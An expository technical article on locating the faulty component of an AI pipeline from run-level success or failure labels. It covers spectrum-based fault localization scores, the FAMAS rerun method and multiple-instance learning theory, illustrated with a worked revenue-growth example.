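# Finding which component of an AI pipeline caused a failure when only the final outcome is labelled

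## The problem: one label for a run, many components that might be at fault

Failure attribution is the task of finding which part of an AI system caused a failure. It has become a research topic because many AI systems are now pipelines, in which several components (language models, search tools, programs) work on a task in turn and pass on their outputs. A person or an automatic check judges the final result, and often nobody labels anything else. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an automatic evaluator can often detect that a task has failed, but finding the step responsible takes costly expert work on records that may be hundreds of steps long.

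An engineer has many runs of a pipeline, each labelled only as failed or succeeded, and wants to work out which component is at fault. Multiple-instance learning, a family of machine-learning methods that learn about parts from labels on wholes, seems well suited to this problem, but its usefulness depends largely on whether its assumptions hold for pipelines.

### One failed run

One example is a pipeline that answers questions about company accounts. A planner breaks the question into subtasks, a retriever fetches figures, a code tool does the arithmetic and a writer composes the answer. A user asks by what percentage a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. Revenue rose from 400 million to 460 million euros, so the right answer is 15%, but the pipeline answers 20%.

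| Step | Component | Output | Verdict of someone who checks the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Fetch both years' revenue, compute the growth, write one sentence | Correct |
| 2 | Retriever | 2023: 400 million | Correct |
| 3 | Retriever | 2024: 480 million | Wrong: a forecast, not the reported figure |
| 4 | Code tool | (480 − 400) / 400 = 20% | Correct arithmetic, wrong value |
| 5 | Writer | Revenue grew by 20% | Faithful to step 4, wrong value |

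The whole execution is one run. Each row is a step, which is one output of one component. The trace is the record of all five steps and the component that produced each one. The last column does not appear in any log.

Steps 4 and 5 contain inherited errors, which are wrong outputs caused by earlier wrong outputs. They complicate diagnosis because the damage can be easier to see in later steps than at its source. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give the example of a plausible but incorrect tool argument that sets off a series of error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may then identify the final retry as the cause.

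### What the log might hold

The minimum record an operator can keep is an outcome flag, which labels each run as failed or succeeded. Suppose 100 runs out of 1,000 failed, and that any component's error makes a run fail. The retriever might err in 10% of runs and the other three components never, or all four might err independently in 2.6% of runs each, because 0.974⁴ is about 0.90. Both pipelines fail 10% of the time, so no number of flags could distinguish them. Statisticians call the components' error rates "not identifiable" from the flags alone.

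A second level of logging adds a coverage record, a table showing which components took part in each run, but not what they output. Questions that need no arithmetic skip the code tool, so if those runs fail less often, that is some evidence that the code tool is at fault. The planner and the writer take part in every run, so the table cannot separate those two. Many real deployments may have little variation in which components run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 case studies with a survey of deployed systems, found predefined workflows in 16 of the 20 cases. If the sequence is completely fixed, every row of the coverage record is the same.

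At the third level the log also holds each component's output. Someone can then see the 480 million and look it up.

Current tracing tools can record all of this, but recording the outputs is usually optional. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for recording what software does, publishes conventions for AI systems, which had "Development" status in the spring of 2026. The basic record is a span, which covers one operation, such as a model call. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span can include the agent's name, the model, the amount of text processed and, if the operation ended in an error, the type of error. The messages themselves are opt-in. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool's name is a recommended field, while its arguments, its result and any retrieved documents are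 opt-in. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that such content is often large and sensitive, which raises storage costs and creates regulatory problems.

An operator who accepts the defaults therefore gets roughly a record of which components ran, plus some details such as error types. Those details help when a component fails with an error, such as a retriever timeout. But if the retriever returns a forecast instead of the accounts, the default log may show nothing unusual.

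### Where the outcome flag comes from

A run can finish without succeeding, so something other than its finishing has to determine whether it is labelled a success or a failure. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose build process ends normally even though the software it built has bugs.

Compilers and test suites can check code automatically, but *Measuring Agents in Production* describes this as a rare case. Practitioners reported how they evaluated 31 deployed systems, and could name more than one method. Of these systems, 74% relied on human judgement, 52% on a language model acting as judge and 42% on fixed rules. Three quarters of the case studies had no benchmark set and depended on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. For agents used in insurance, feedback came only through delayed consequences, such as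 financial losses or held-up approvals for patients.

In evaluations the verdict comes from a grader, which Anthropic defines as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. Graders make mistakes too. For example, Anthropic reports that a model failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define a standard event for recording a verdict from any source, with a label such as pass or fail, a numerical score and a free-text explanation.

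### Multiple-instance learning and the any-fault rule

Multiple-instance learning got its name from a problem in drug design. A drug molecule works by binding to a pocket in a larger molecule, and whether it binds depends largely on its shape. But a molecule keeps changing shape as its bonds rotate. An experiment shows whether the molecule is active, but not which of its shapes did the binding. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) addresses how to learn the required shape from such results.

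They explained the difficulty with the example of a locksmith who wants to know what kind of key opens a supply-room door. Each member of staff has a key that fits, but hands over a whole key chain without saying which key it is, and the locksmith may not try the door. The locksmith can only look for a shape that occurs on every chain. Key chains from other businesses also help if none of their keys opens the door, because the locksmith can rule out every shape on them. In the drug problem, inactive molecules correspond to these other key chains.

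Dietterich and colleagues tested algorithms that predict which molecules smell of musk. The best was right 89% of the time, and those that ignored the ambiguity about which of a molecule's shapes binds did very poorly. The 89% is the share of whole molecules classified correctly. It doesn't measure how often the algorithm identified the shape that binds, which is what someone looking for a faulty component would want to know.

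Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated the rule in the vocabulary that later work uses. The labelled whole is a bag and its unlabelled parts are instances. A bag is positive if at least one instance in it is positive, and negative only if all of them are negative. For a pipeline, the run is the bag, and the steps or component outputs are the instances. "Positive" means something bad here: failed, for a run, and faulty, for an instance. The assumption then becomes the any-fault rule, that a run fails if and only if at least one of its instances is faulty:

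y = max(z₁, ..., zₙ)

Here y is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and zᵢ is 1 if instance i is faulty and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, nearly all firm information about individual instances comes from successful runs. Four instances have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of sound and faulty. A success leaves only the pattern in which all four are sound, so one outcome label gives four instance labels, whereas a failure leaves the other 15 patterns. If an output in a failed run also occurs in a successful one, that output must be sound, and only the rest need to be searched for the fault.

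A false success therefore does more harm than a false failure. An operator who labels a run as failed only when a user complains will mark every output in an unnoticed failure as sound, including the output that caused the failure.

Pipelines fit the theory badly in two ways. First, the rule may not hold, because a run can succeed despite faulty steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a question-answering run that reached the right answer after eight wasted search cycles and a check that contradicted the checker's own reasoning. Second, the usual formulation, as in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018), assumes that the instances in a bag have no order and do not depend on one another. Keys on a chain meet that assumption, but steps in a run do not, because the code tool's 20% follows directly from the retriever's 480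 million.

### What counts as an instance

The mathematics doesn't determine how to divide a run into instances, and researchers have done it differently. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) assigns blame to agents, giving each agent in a failed run either a "clean" label or one or more types of error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score individual steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies chains of mathematical reasoning, uses everything up to a given step as the instance.

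Their reason is that later steps inherit earlier errors, so once a chain contains a mistake, they argue, the correctness of each later step taken alone is no longer well defined. In the accounts example, step 4 divides correctly but gets the wrong result. We can still say clearly whether everything up to step 4 contains an error.

| Instance | Labels in the failed run (1 = faulty) |
|---|---|
| Component | planner 0, retriever 1, code tool ?, writer ? |
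| Step | 0, 0, 1, ?, ? |
| Everything up to a step | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The values of the question marks depend on whether an inherited error counts as a fault. Labels in the bottom row never return to 0 after the first 1, which marks where the run went wrong. But the last instance always has the same label as the whole run, so a model can predict every run's label from that instance alone without learning where errors begin.

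Using components as instances also loses detail, because it merges a retriever's good and bad calls into one instance. What counts as a step also depends on the trace format. Huang and colleagues built their labelling tool to read six formats, each with its own vocabulary of steps. In one of them, a single text field can contain several rounds of thinking, searching and answering that the tool has to separate.

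### Three questions about blame

Someone who asks which component is at fault may want to know how often each component produces errors, which step went wrong in a particular run, or which correction would have made that run succeed. The answer to each question can be a different component.

Suppose that over 1,000 runs the writer makes an error in 60, usually by rounding badly or dropping a unit, the retriever in 25, and the other two in fewer. Now add one slip to the failed run above: the planner wrote that the accounts are in dollars, when they are in euros. The component that errs most often is the writer, which made no error of its own here. The first step to go wrong was the planner's. But a growth percentage does not depend on the currency, so correcting the plan would still have led to 480 million and an answer of 20%. Correcting the retriever's second output would have saved the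 run. (Had the retriever found the right figure in the first place, the run would have succeeded with a faulty plan in it, contrary to the any-fault rule.)

*DCFA* (2026) makes part of this separation by contrasting work that identifies all the errors in a trace with work that looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the test, which is to correct the action at one step, let the rest of the run unfold from there, and see whether it now succeeds. Several steps may pass this test. In the accounts run, replacing the code tool's output with 15% also makes the run succeed, although the code tool calculated correctly. By convention, the decisive step is the earliest one that passes, here step 3.

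Outcome labels from many runs are most directly useful for estimating how often each component errs. A single failed run has one label, which shows only that the run failed, so finding the component at fault requires using the run's outputs, what was learned from other runs, or the results of running it again.

There are four main ways to find the faulty component. An engineer can compare which components took part in failed and successful runs and compute a fault score for each, which requires only the run labels and a record of which components each run used. If the components' outputs were also recorded, the engineer can train a model to recognise faulty ones from the run labels, using a pooling function to combine the outputs' scores into one prediction for the run. A more direct method is to correct one component's output, rerun the pipeline and see whether the outcome changes. Finally,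 a person or a language model can read the trace and identify the error. Researchers test this approach on benchmarks of failed runs in which annotators have marked the decisive error.

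## Comparing which components ran in failed and successful runs

For over two decades, software engineers have looked for bugs by comparing failed and successful runs, a method called spectrum-based fault localization. They run a program's tests, record which lines of code each test executes (the "spectrum") and rank the lines by how strongly their execution correlates with failure.

Treating the components of a pipeline like lines of code is reasonable for several reasons. Nobody has to judge the components' outputs, so it doesn't matter that a forecast looks just like a reported figure. Default logs often contain the necessary data. The method also tolerates exceptions to the any-fault rule. Some runs can succeed despite a faulty retriever's errors, as long as runs that use the retriever still fail more often than the others. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama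 and colleagues, 2026) still describes the approach as the baseline for automated debugging, because it is efficient and easy to deploy.

### Four counts and two scores

For each component, the engineer needs four counts:

- F₁, the failed runs in which it took part
- F₀, the failed runs in which it did not
- S₁, the successful runs in which it took part
- S₀, the successful runs in which it did not

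Many formulas turn these counts into a "suspiciousness" score. Two of the best known are Ochiai and Tarantula:

Ochiai = F₁ / √((F₁ + F₀) × (F₁ + S₁))

Tarantula = f / (f + s), where f = F₁ / (F₁ + F₀) and s = S₁ / (S₁ + S₀)

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failed runs that used the component and the share of the component's runs that failed. Tarantula compares the share of failed runs that used the component with the share of successful runs that used it.

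Suppose the accounts pipeline has ten recorded runs, four of which failed. Some users supplied the figures themselves, so the retriever did not run, and some questions needed no arithmetic.

| Component | F₁ | F₀ | S₁ | S₀ | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Planner | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Writer | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
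| Code tool | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The retriever's Ochiai score is 4 / √(4 × 6) = 0.82, and both formulas rank it first. The scores are only useful for ranking components, so 0.82 is not the probability that the retriever is at fault. Ten runs are also too few to rule out chance. If four of the ten runs had failed at random, all four would have been among the six that used the retriever about 7% of the time.

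The planner ran every time, so its presence doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. It still gets an Ochiai score of 4 / √(4 × 10) = 0.63, which ranks it above the code tool. Any component that always runs gets an Ochiai score equal to the square root of the failure rate, so the planner would score 0.95 if nine of the ten runs had failed. Tarantula always gives such a component 0.5, so 0.5 can serve as a neutral value.

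Tarantula has a different weakness, which is that it can give a component the highest possible score based on a single run. Suppose the pipeline also has a currency converter, which ran only once, in a run that failed. Its Tarantula score is 1, the maximum, while its Ochiai score is 0.5, below the planner's.

### Correcting for components that always run

Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, dealt with this problem in ordinary programs. Their method, which they call statistical debugging, doesn't count lines of code. It counts predicates, which are conditions that are true or false at some point in the program, such as "this function returned a negative number". Each run produces a report with one bit for its outcome and one bit for each predicate. For a predicate P, they compute:

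Failure(P) = the share of runs that failed, among those in which P was true

Context(P) = the share of runs that failed, among those that checked P at all

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

"Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation" gives the example of a program that checks whether f, the address of some data, is empty. If it is, the program sets x to 0 and then crashes when it tries to use f. The predicate "x is 0" is true only in runs that crash, so its Failure score is 1. But every run that reaches that line will crash, so its Context score is also 1, and its Increase, which is Failure minus Context, is 0. The predicate "f is empty" also has a Failure score of 1, but successful runs go through that check too, so its Context is lower and its Increase is positive. The subtraction therefore helps trace an inherited error to where it began instead of to a later symptom.

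In a pipeline, the simplest predicate is "this component ran". Its context is all ten runs, 40% of which failed. The retriever's Increase is 4/6 − 4/10 = 0.27, the code tool's is 2/6 − 4/10 = −0.07, and the planner's and the writer's are both exactly 0. Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero. This rule also guards against cases like the currency converter.

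An Increase of 0 does not rule out the planner as a cause. Its score would be 0 even if it had caused all four failures, because there is no run without it to compare with. (The planner and the writer form an ambiguity group, a set of components that always run together.) More detailed predicates can help. For example, "the planner produced more than five subtasks" will be true in some runs and false in others, so its Increase can differ from zero. But someone has to think of the predicate, and the log has to contain enough of the planner's output to evaluate it.

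### Several faults at once

The ten-run example is easy because the retriever ran in every failed run. If two components are faulty, neither will account for all the failures, and the failures caused by each one make the other look less faulty.

Liblit and colleagues encountered this with MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in software. When they ranked predicates by the number of failed runs in which they were true, the top one was true in 5,045 failed runs but also in 22,554 successful ones. Such predicates are true in failures from many bugs but aren't specific to any of them. A long command line is one example, because the more options a user sets, the more unusual code the program executes. When they ranked by Increase instead, the top predicate was true only in failed runs, but in just 23 of them, so it covered a special case of one bug. They chose to rank by the harmonic mean of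 Increase and a logarithmic measure of how many failures the predicate covers. The new top predicate was true in 1,585 failed runs and no successful ones.

To separate the bugs, the algorithm picks the top-ranked predicate, discards every run in which it was true, re-ranks the other predicates on the remaining runs, and repeats. This simulates a programmer fixing the worst bug and then looking at what still fails. In the accounts example, discarding the retriever's six runs leaves four successful runs and no failures to explain.

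Liblit and colleagues tested their algorithm by planting nine bugs in MOSS and running it on about 32,000 random inputs. One bug never occurred, and another occurred but never caused a failure. The algorithm selected 21 of 202,998 predicates, and the first eight covered all seven remaining bugs. One of the seven produced wrong output without a crash. They labelled those failures by comparing the output with that of a correct version, so the method can work with any outcome flag, not just crashes.

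Finding each bug in the five case studies required between 10 and 40 failed runs in which the bug's predictor was true. The total number of runs depends on how rare the bug is. If a bug makes 2% of all runs fail, collecting 20 such failures takes about 1,000 runs, and one very rare bug required 21,000. A pipeline would probably need more, because many of the predicates in the case studies were true almost exclusively in failed runs, while a retriever that errs in one call out of ten produces a much weaker contrast between failed and successful runs.

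Navaratnarajah and colleagues note that multiple faults are still a problem for the simpler scores because one fault can mask another. Later methods reduce the problem. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) reports that its method cut the effort wasted on inspecting correct code by 30% to 90% compared with the best standard score.

### How well the scores work on real software

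Rezaalipour and Furia (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*, tested seven techniques on 135 real bugs from 13 Python projects. They counted a line as faulty if the programmers' fix had affected it. Ochiai and Tarantula each ranked a faulty line first for 12% of the bugs, in the top three for 30%, in the top five for 43% and in the top ten for 54%.

These were the best results among the four families of techniques compared. The second-best family makes hundreds of small changes to the program and reruns the tests after each one. It took over four hours per bug, compared with about ten minutes for the spectrum-based scores. A combination of all four families ranked a faulty line first for 20% of the bugs.

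The percentages don't carry over to pipelines. Ochiai ranked 2,521 lines on average, so putting the right one first 12% of the time is far better than chance. In a pipeline with four components, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The conditions were also favourable because all the failing tests for a given bug had the same cause.

The spectrum-based scores ranked a faulty line first for only 6% of bugs in data science projects, against 20% in developer tools. Data science projects may be the better comparison for AI pipelines. In one data science bug, a programmer had passed a wrong setting to a neural network layer. Building the layers involves several functions, so the execution record was long and the fault was hard to find. A wrong figure passed from the retriever to the code tool and then to the writer creates a similar problem.

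Tests with planted faults can make this method look more accurate than tests with real faults do. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) studied programs with one planted fault each. Ochiai ranked the fault first in 49% of the 1,720 cases where it belonged to the largest group of suspicious statements linked by dependence on one another, and in 3% of the 164 cases where it lay outside that group. Rezaalipour and Furia point out that many findings from artificial faults in Java programs did not hold for real ones.

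Some developers of AI agents already use these scores, but don't rely on them alone. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes a system that ranks an agent's skills and tools by Ochiai score, then runs further checks on those ranked near the top, such as unit tests of a tool. If the scores are all similar, the system goes back to the complete traces.

### Rerunning a failed task

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts spectrum-based scoring to identify which step went wrong in a particular run, which a score for the retriever as a whole does not show. Its tool, FAMAS, repeats the same task many times to look for the decisive error in one failed run.

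One example is a task that asks for the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in a University of Leicester paper. In the failed run, an agent searched the web with a poor description and got the wrong results, and a later retry did no better. Of four further runs, two failed and two succeeded. The poor search tended to recur in the failed runs, while the successful ones used a better search. A language model given the failed trace instead attributed the failure to a file-reading step whose log entry contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

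FAMAS works in four stages:

1. It runs the failed task another 20 times and labels each outcome.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each log in small chunks and turns it into triples of agent, action and resulting state, for example "web agent, search, page with the wrong paper".
3. The model then merges triples that have the same agent and the same meaning, so that differences in wording do not count as differences in behaviour.
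4. FAMAS scores each triple from the original failed run and blames the one with the highest score.

Each triple includes the resulting state, so FAMAS uses the content of the runs as well as which components ran. It can therefore single out a component that runs every time if, for example, a particular bad plan from that component appears mainly in failed runs.

The score starts from a standard formula, Kulczynski2, which is the ordinary average of the two shares whose geometric mean is Ochiai. Ge and colleagues then add factors for the habits of agents:

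Score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is Kulczynski2, except that a run containing the triple n times counts as 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of a run. β is the triple's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the triple. These two factors are meant to keep busy agents from getting all the highest scores. α raises the score of triples that occur repeatedly in the original failed run, on the reasoning that a system stuck on an error keeps retrying. α equals 1 for a triple that occurs once and, by the formula, about 7.6 for one that occurs twice. Since (1 + β) × (1 + γ) cannot exceed 4, a repeated triple can easily score higher than one that occurs once but is much more strongly associated with failure.

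Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on 184 failed traces from Who&When, a benchmark in which experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. FAMAS identified the right agent in 106 traces and the right step in 54 (29.35%).

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reads the trace (best of three prompts in each column) | 51.9% | 13.5% |
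| The same, with the task's correct answer supplied | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula on the reruns | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai on the reruns | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

Tarantula did badly because it depends on successful runs, and some tasks may fail every time. It also gives the same maximum score to every triple that occurs only in failed runs, and Ge and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a miss. When every rerun fails, Ochiai still ranks the triples, but only by how many runs contain them, so a harmless routine step can come first.

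The average combines very different results on two kinds of trace. On 126 short traces from automatically generated systems, FAMAS found the right step 23.8% of the time, slightly more than random choice (19.1%) but less than GPT-4o when given the correct answer (25.5%). On 58 mostly longer traces, FAMAS found the right step 41.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random choice. All 58 came from a single hand-built system, so it's unclear how well FAMAS would work on others.

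Ge and colleagues also removed parts of the score to see what each contributed. The full score found the right step in 54 traces, compared with 39 for plain Kulczynski2. Removing either β or γ lowered the number to 51, and removing the two adjustments for repetition lowered it to 43. Much of the gain over Kulczynski2 therefore comes from accounting for how often a step recurs within a run. With only five reruns, FAMAS still found the right step in 46 traces on average.

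Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and 248 minutes for traces from the hand-built system. A deployment log cannot replace the reruns, because it typically contains one run each of many different tasks. A component in such a log may look suspicious only because the pipeline uses it for the hardest questions, whereas repeating a single task keeps the difficulty constant. To use FAMAS, an operator has to be able to rerun the pipeline on the failed task with the same documents and tools, and to label every new outcome.

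## Learning to recognise faulty outputs from labels on whole runs

A coverage record cannot show whether the planner or the writer caused a failure, and FAMAS can do so only by repeating the failed task many times. Multiple-instance learning learns from what each component produced, so it needs neither reruns nor variation in which components run.

The main advantage is that a pattern learned on one task can carry over to others. Suppose most of the retriever's mistakes come from documents headed "Outlook" instead of "Annual report". Outputs from such documents will appear in failed runs about revenue, staff numbers and debt. A model that has learned the pattern can flag step 3 of a single new run about a different company, even if every run uses the same components in the same order.

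But the model can learn a pattern only if it appears in the data. If the log holds only "2024: 480 million", nothing marks the figure as a forecast, and no number of flags will help. The engineer therefore has to choose whether the model receives each output alone, with the component's input, or with the whole trace up to that point. This choice also affects how the model scores inherited errors. On its own, (480 − 400) / 400 = 20% looks like the correct divisions in successful runs, so it should get a low score. A model that also receives the retriever's output may give it a high score.

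### Training step by step

The usual training procedure repeats four operations:

1. **Score.** An existing language model turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network maps the embedding to a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that output i is faulty.
2. **Pool.** A pooling function combines the scores into P, the predicted probability that the run failed.
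3. **Compare.** A loss function measures how far P is from the outcome flag y (1 for a failure). The standard choice is L = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P). If P is 0.748, the loss is 0.29 when the run did fail and 1.38 when it succeeded.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.

The same network scores every output in every run, so lowering the score of one plan also lowers the scores of similar plans in other runs. This lets the network learn from a thousand flags together, even though each flag gives very little information about any single output.

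### Pooling functions

Max pooling is a direct translation of the any-fault rule:

P = max(p₁, ..., pₙ)

For a run with three outputs scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it predicts failure with probability 0.6. Only the highest-scoring output affects the prediction, so the network learns only from that output. If the network initially scores the writer's sentence too high, each failed run raises that score further and leaves the retriever's score unchanged, until successful runs with similar sentences lower the writer's score. Ilse and colleagues also warn that training on the maximum leads to vanishing gradients, which are updates too small for the network to learn from.

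Noisy-OR uses all the scores. It treats them as the probabilities of independent faults and computes the chance that at least one fault occurred:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

The same three scores give 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.748. Once the run has failed, Bayes' rule gives the probability bᵢ that output i is faulty. Since a faulty output always makes the run fail, the rule reduces to a division:

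bᵢ = pᵢ / P

The blame is therefore 0.80, 0.40 and 0.13. Each number is the probability that a particular output was faulty, given that the run failed. Their sum, 1.34 when computed from the unrounded values, is the expected number of faulty outputs in the failed run. It can exceed 1 because a run can contain several faulty outputs.

The blame also determines what the network learns. With noisy-OR and the loss above, each update changes the log-odds of each score in proportion to a target minus the current score. The target is 0 for every output in a successful run, and the blame bᵢ for output i in a failed run.

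| Pooling | P | Push on the three scores if the run failed | Push if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.600 | +0.40, 0, 0 | −0.60, 0, 0 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.748 | +0.20, +0.10, +0.03 | −0.60, −0.30, −0.10 |

A failed run thus raises all three scores a little, including those of sound outputs. Successful runs correct this. Suppose outputs like the second and third also occur in many successful runs, which lower their scores to 0.05 and 0.01, while the first stays at 0.6. In the next failed run of this kind, the three outputs receive blame of 0.96, 0.08 and 0.02. The first now receives nearly all the blame, even though no individual output has been labelled.

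Under noisy-OR, small scores can add up in long runs. Fifty outputs that each score 0.05 give a failure probability of 92%, although none of them looks suspicious. Averaging the scores can instead make the result too low. A run of four outputs gets only 0.25 if one is certainly faulty and the other three score 0. Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to pool instance scores.

Attention pooling, which they proposed, doesn't fix the formula in advance. It combines the embeddings h₁, ..., hₙ instead of the scores, using weights that the network learns:

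aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V hⱼ))

R = a₁h₁ + ... + aₙhₙ

P = g(R)

Here V and w hold learned parameters, and g is a classifier that maps the combined embedding R to a failure probability. The fraction turns arbitrary numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If the expression inside exp is 2, 1 and 0 for three outputs, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A gated version multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1, because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and may miss complex relations.

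Ideally, the largest weights in a failed run fall on the faulty outputs. But a weight is an output's share of influence on the prediction, not its probability of being faulty. Two certainly faulty outputs might each get a weight of 0.5, whereas noisy-OR can assign each a blame of 1. The weights also sum to one in a successful run, which may contain no faulty outputs. Ilse and colleagues therefore describe the weights as a proxy for instance scores.

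### Why copying the run's label can work

An even simpler procedure is to skip pooling, give every output the label of its run and train an ordinary classifier on the outputs. Under the any-fault rule, the only mistakes in the copied labels are sound outputs labelled faulty, though these may be most of the outputs in a failed run.

Take a pipeline with four components that each err in 10% of runs, independently of one another. If the retriever's output is faulty, the run has certainly failed. If the output is sound, the run has failed only if at least one of the other three components erred, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. In 1,000 runs, with one output per component, the expected counts are:

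| | In failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 faulty outputs | 400 | 0 |
| 3,600 sound outputs | 976 | 2,624 |

Every faulty output gets the right label, while 27.1% of the sound ones get the wrong one. Statisticians call this one-sided noise.

About 71% of the outputs labelled "failed" are sound, but a classifier can still learn from the labels because it compares kinds of output. A faulty kind occurs only in failed runs, whereas a sound kind occurs in failed runs about 27% of the time. Suppose the log contains five "Outlook" figures, each from a different run, and all five runs failed. If "Outlook" figures were sound, the probability of all five runs failing would be 0.271⁵, or about 0.15%.

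Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, generalised this observation. They showed that any class of patterns that an algorithm can learn efficiently despite one-sided random noise can also be learned efficiently from labelled bags. The result applies widely. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that researchers know how to learn with such noise in every case where they know how to learn efficiently from clean labels, although nobody had proved that this is always possible.

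The proof requires every instance in every bag to be an independent draw from a single distribution, so that every sound instance has the same chance of getting a wrong label. A pipeline breaks this requirement even if its components err independently, because a plan and a calculation don't come from the same distribution, and components differ in how often they err. If the retriever errs in 30% of runs and the other three components in 1% each, a sound plan is part of a failed run 31% of the time, but a sound retriever output only 3% of the time.

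Longer runs also make the copied labels noisier. If a run has 20 outputs and each is faulty 10% of the time, the probability that a sound output is in a failed run is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%. The gap between sound and faulty kinds of output shrinks from 73 percentage points to 14, so an engineer needs more data to detect it.

### Guarantees for runs and guarantees for outputs

Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, dropped the independence assumption and allowed any dependence among the instances in a bag. Their results also cover rules other than the any-fault rule, such as "the run fails if at least two outputs are faulty", provided the learner knows the rule in advance. They proved that the number of labelled bags needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag. Going from 10 outputs per run to 1,000 triples the logarithm. For the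 any-fault rule and some related ones, they also showed how to build a bag classifier from an ordinary learning algorithm that can handle one-sided errors, with computing time that grows polynomially with bag size.

All of this concerns predicting the labels of whole bags. Sabato and Tishby point out that the labels of single instances are not learnable in general. In their counterexample, every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, so every bag is positive and a learner cannot tell from the labels which type of instance is which. A pipeline whose planner always errs and whose writer never does would produce data of this kind. An operator could correctly predict that every run will fail without being able to tell from the outcomes whether the planner or the writer is at fault.

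*Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) replaces independence with a weaker condition that makes the instances learnable: whenever a negative instance occurs, its bag must have at least some minimum probability γ of being negative. The paper illustrates this with photographs labelled by whether they contain a spoon. If a fork lies beside every spoon and never appears without one, it is impossible to tell from the labels which object is the spoon. A few photographs of a fork alone would be enough to distinguish them.

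For a pipeline, every kind of sound output must also occur in successful runs. The four-component example meets this condition with γ = 0.9³ = 0.729. The condition fails if the writer outputs an apology for missing figures only after the retriever has made a mistake. Like the fork, the apology is then a sound response that never occurs in a successful run.

When the condition holds, Doran and Ray's learning rule considers only classifiers that label every output from a successful run as sound, and picks the one that labels the most outputs from failed runs as faulty. They proved that this gives an accurate instance classifier if there is enough data. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ, so the pipeline with 20 outputs, where γ is 0.135, needs more than five times as many as the one with four. The proof bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing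 time, and the search is intractable for some types of classifier.

Ranking instances is easier than classifying them. Let c(x) be the probability that a run has failed, given that it contains output x. For a faulty output c(x) is 1, and for a sound output it is at most 1 − γ, so sorting by c(x) puts every faulty output above every sound one. An ordinary learner trained on copied labels estimates c(x). Doran and Ray therefore predicted that standard supervised methods would rank instances well without a multiple-instance algorithm, and their experiments on 55 datasets supported this. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) reports that some known problems with copied labels in linear classifiers are much less likely in neural networks.

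Someone debugging a pipeline often needs only a ranking, because it shows which output to inspect first. The scores themselves can be mistaken for the probability that each output is faulty. In the four-component example, even a perfectly trained model would give a sound output a score of 0.271, which is the probability that something else in the run went wrong.

Doran and Ray proved that if runs have at most m outputs, a classifier's error rate on runs is at most m times its error rate on outputs. But a low error rate on runs does not guarantee a low error rate on outputs. They say it is unclear whether a classifier trained to fit run labels will label individual outputs correctly, so anyone using one for diagnosis has to check it against labelled outputs.

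### From labels on responses to scores for sentences

*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to score sentences or reasoning steps from a single label on the whole response. In its mathematics task, the bag is a worked solution, the instances are its steps, and the training label is whether the solution is correct. The data come from PRM800K, in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong, and these step labels were used to check the system's scores.

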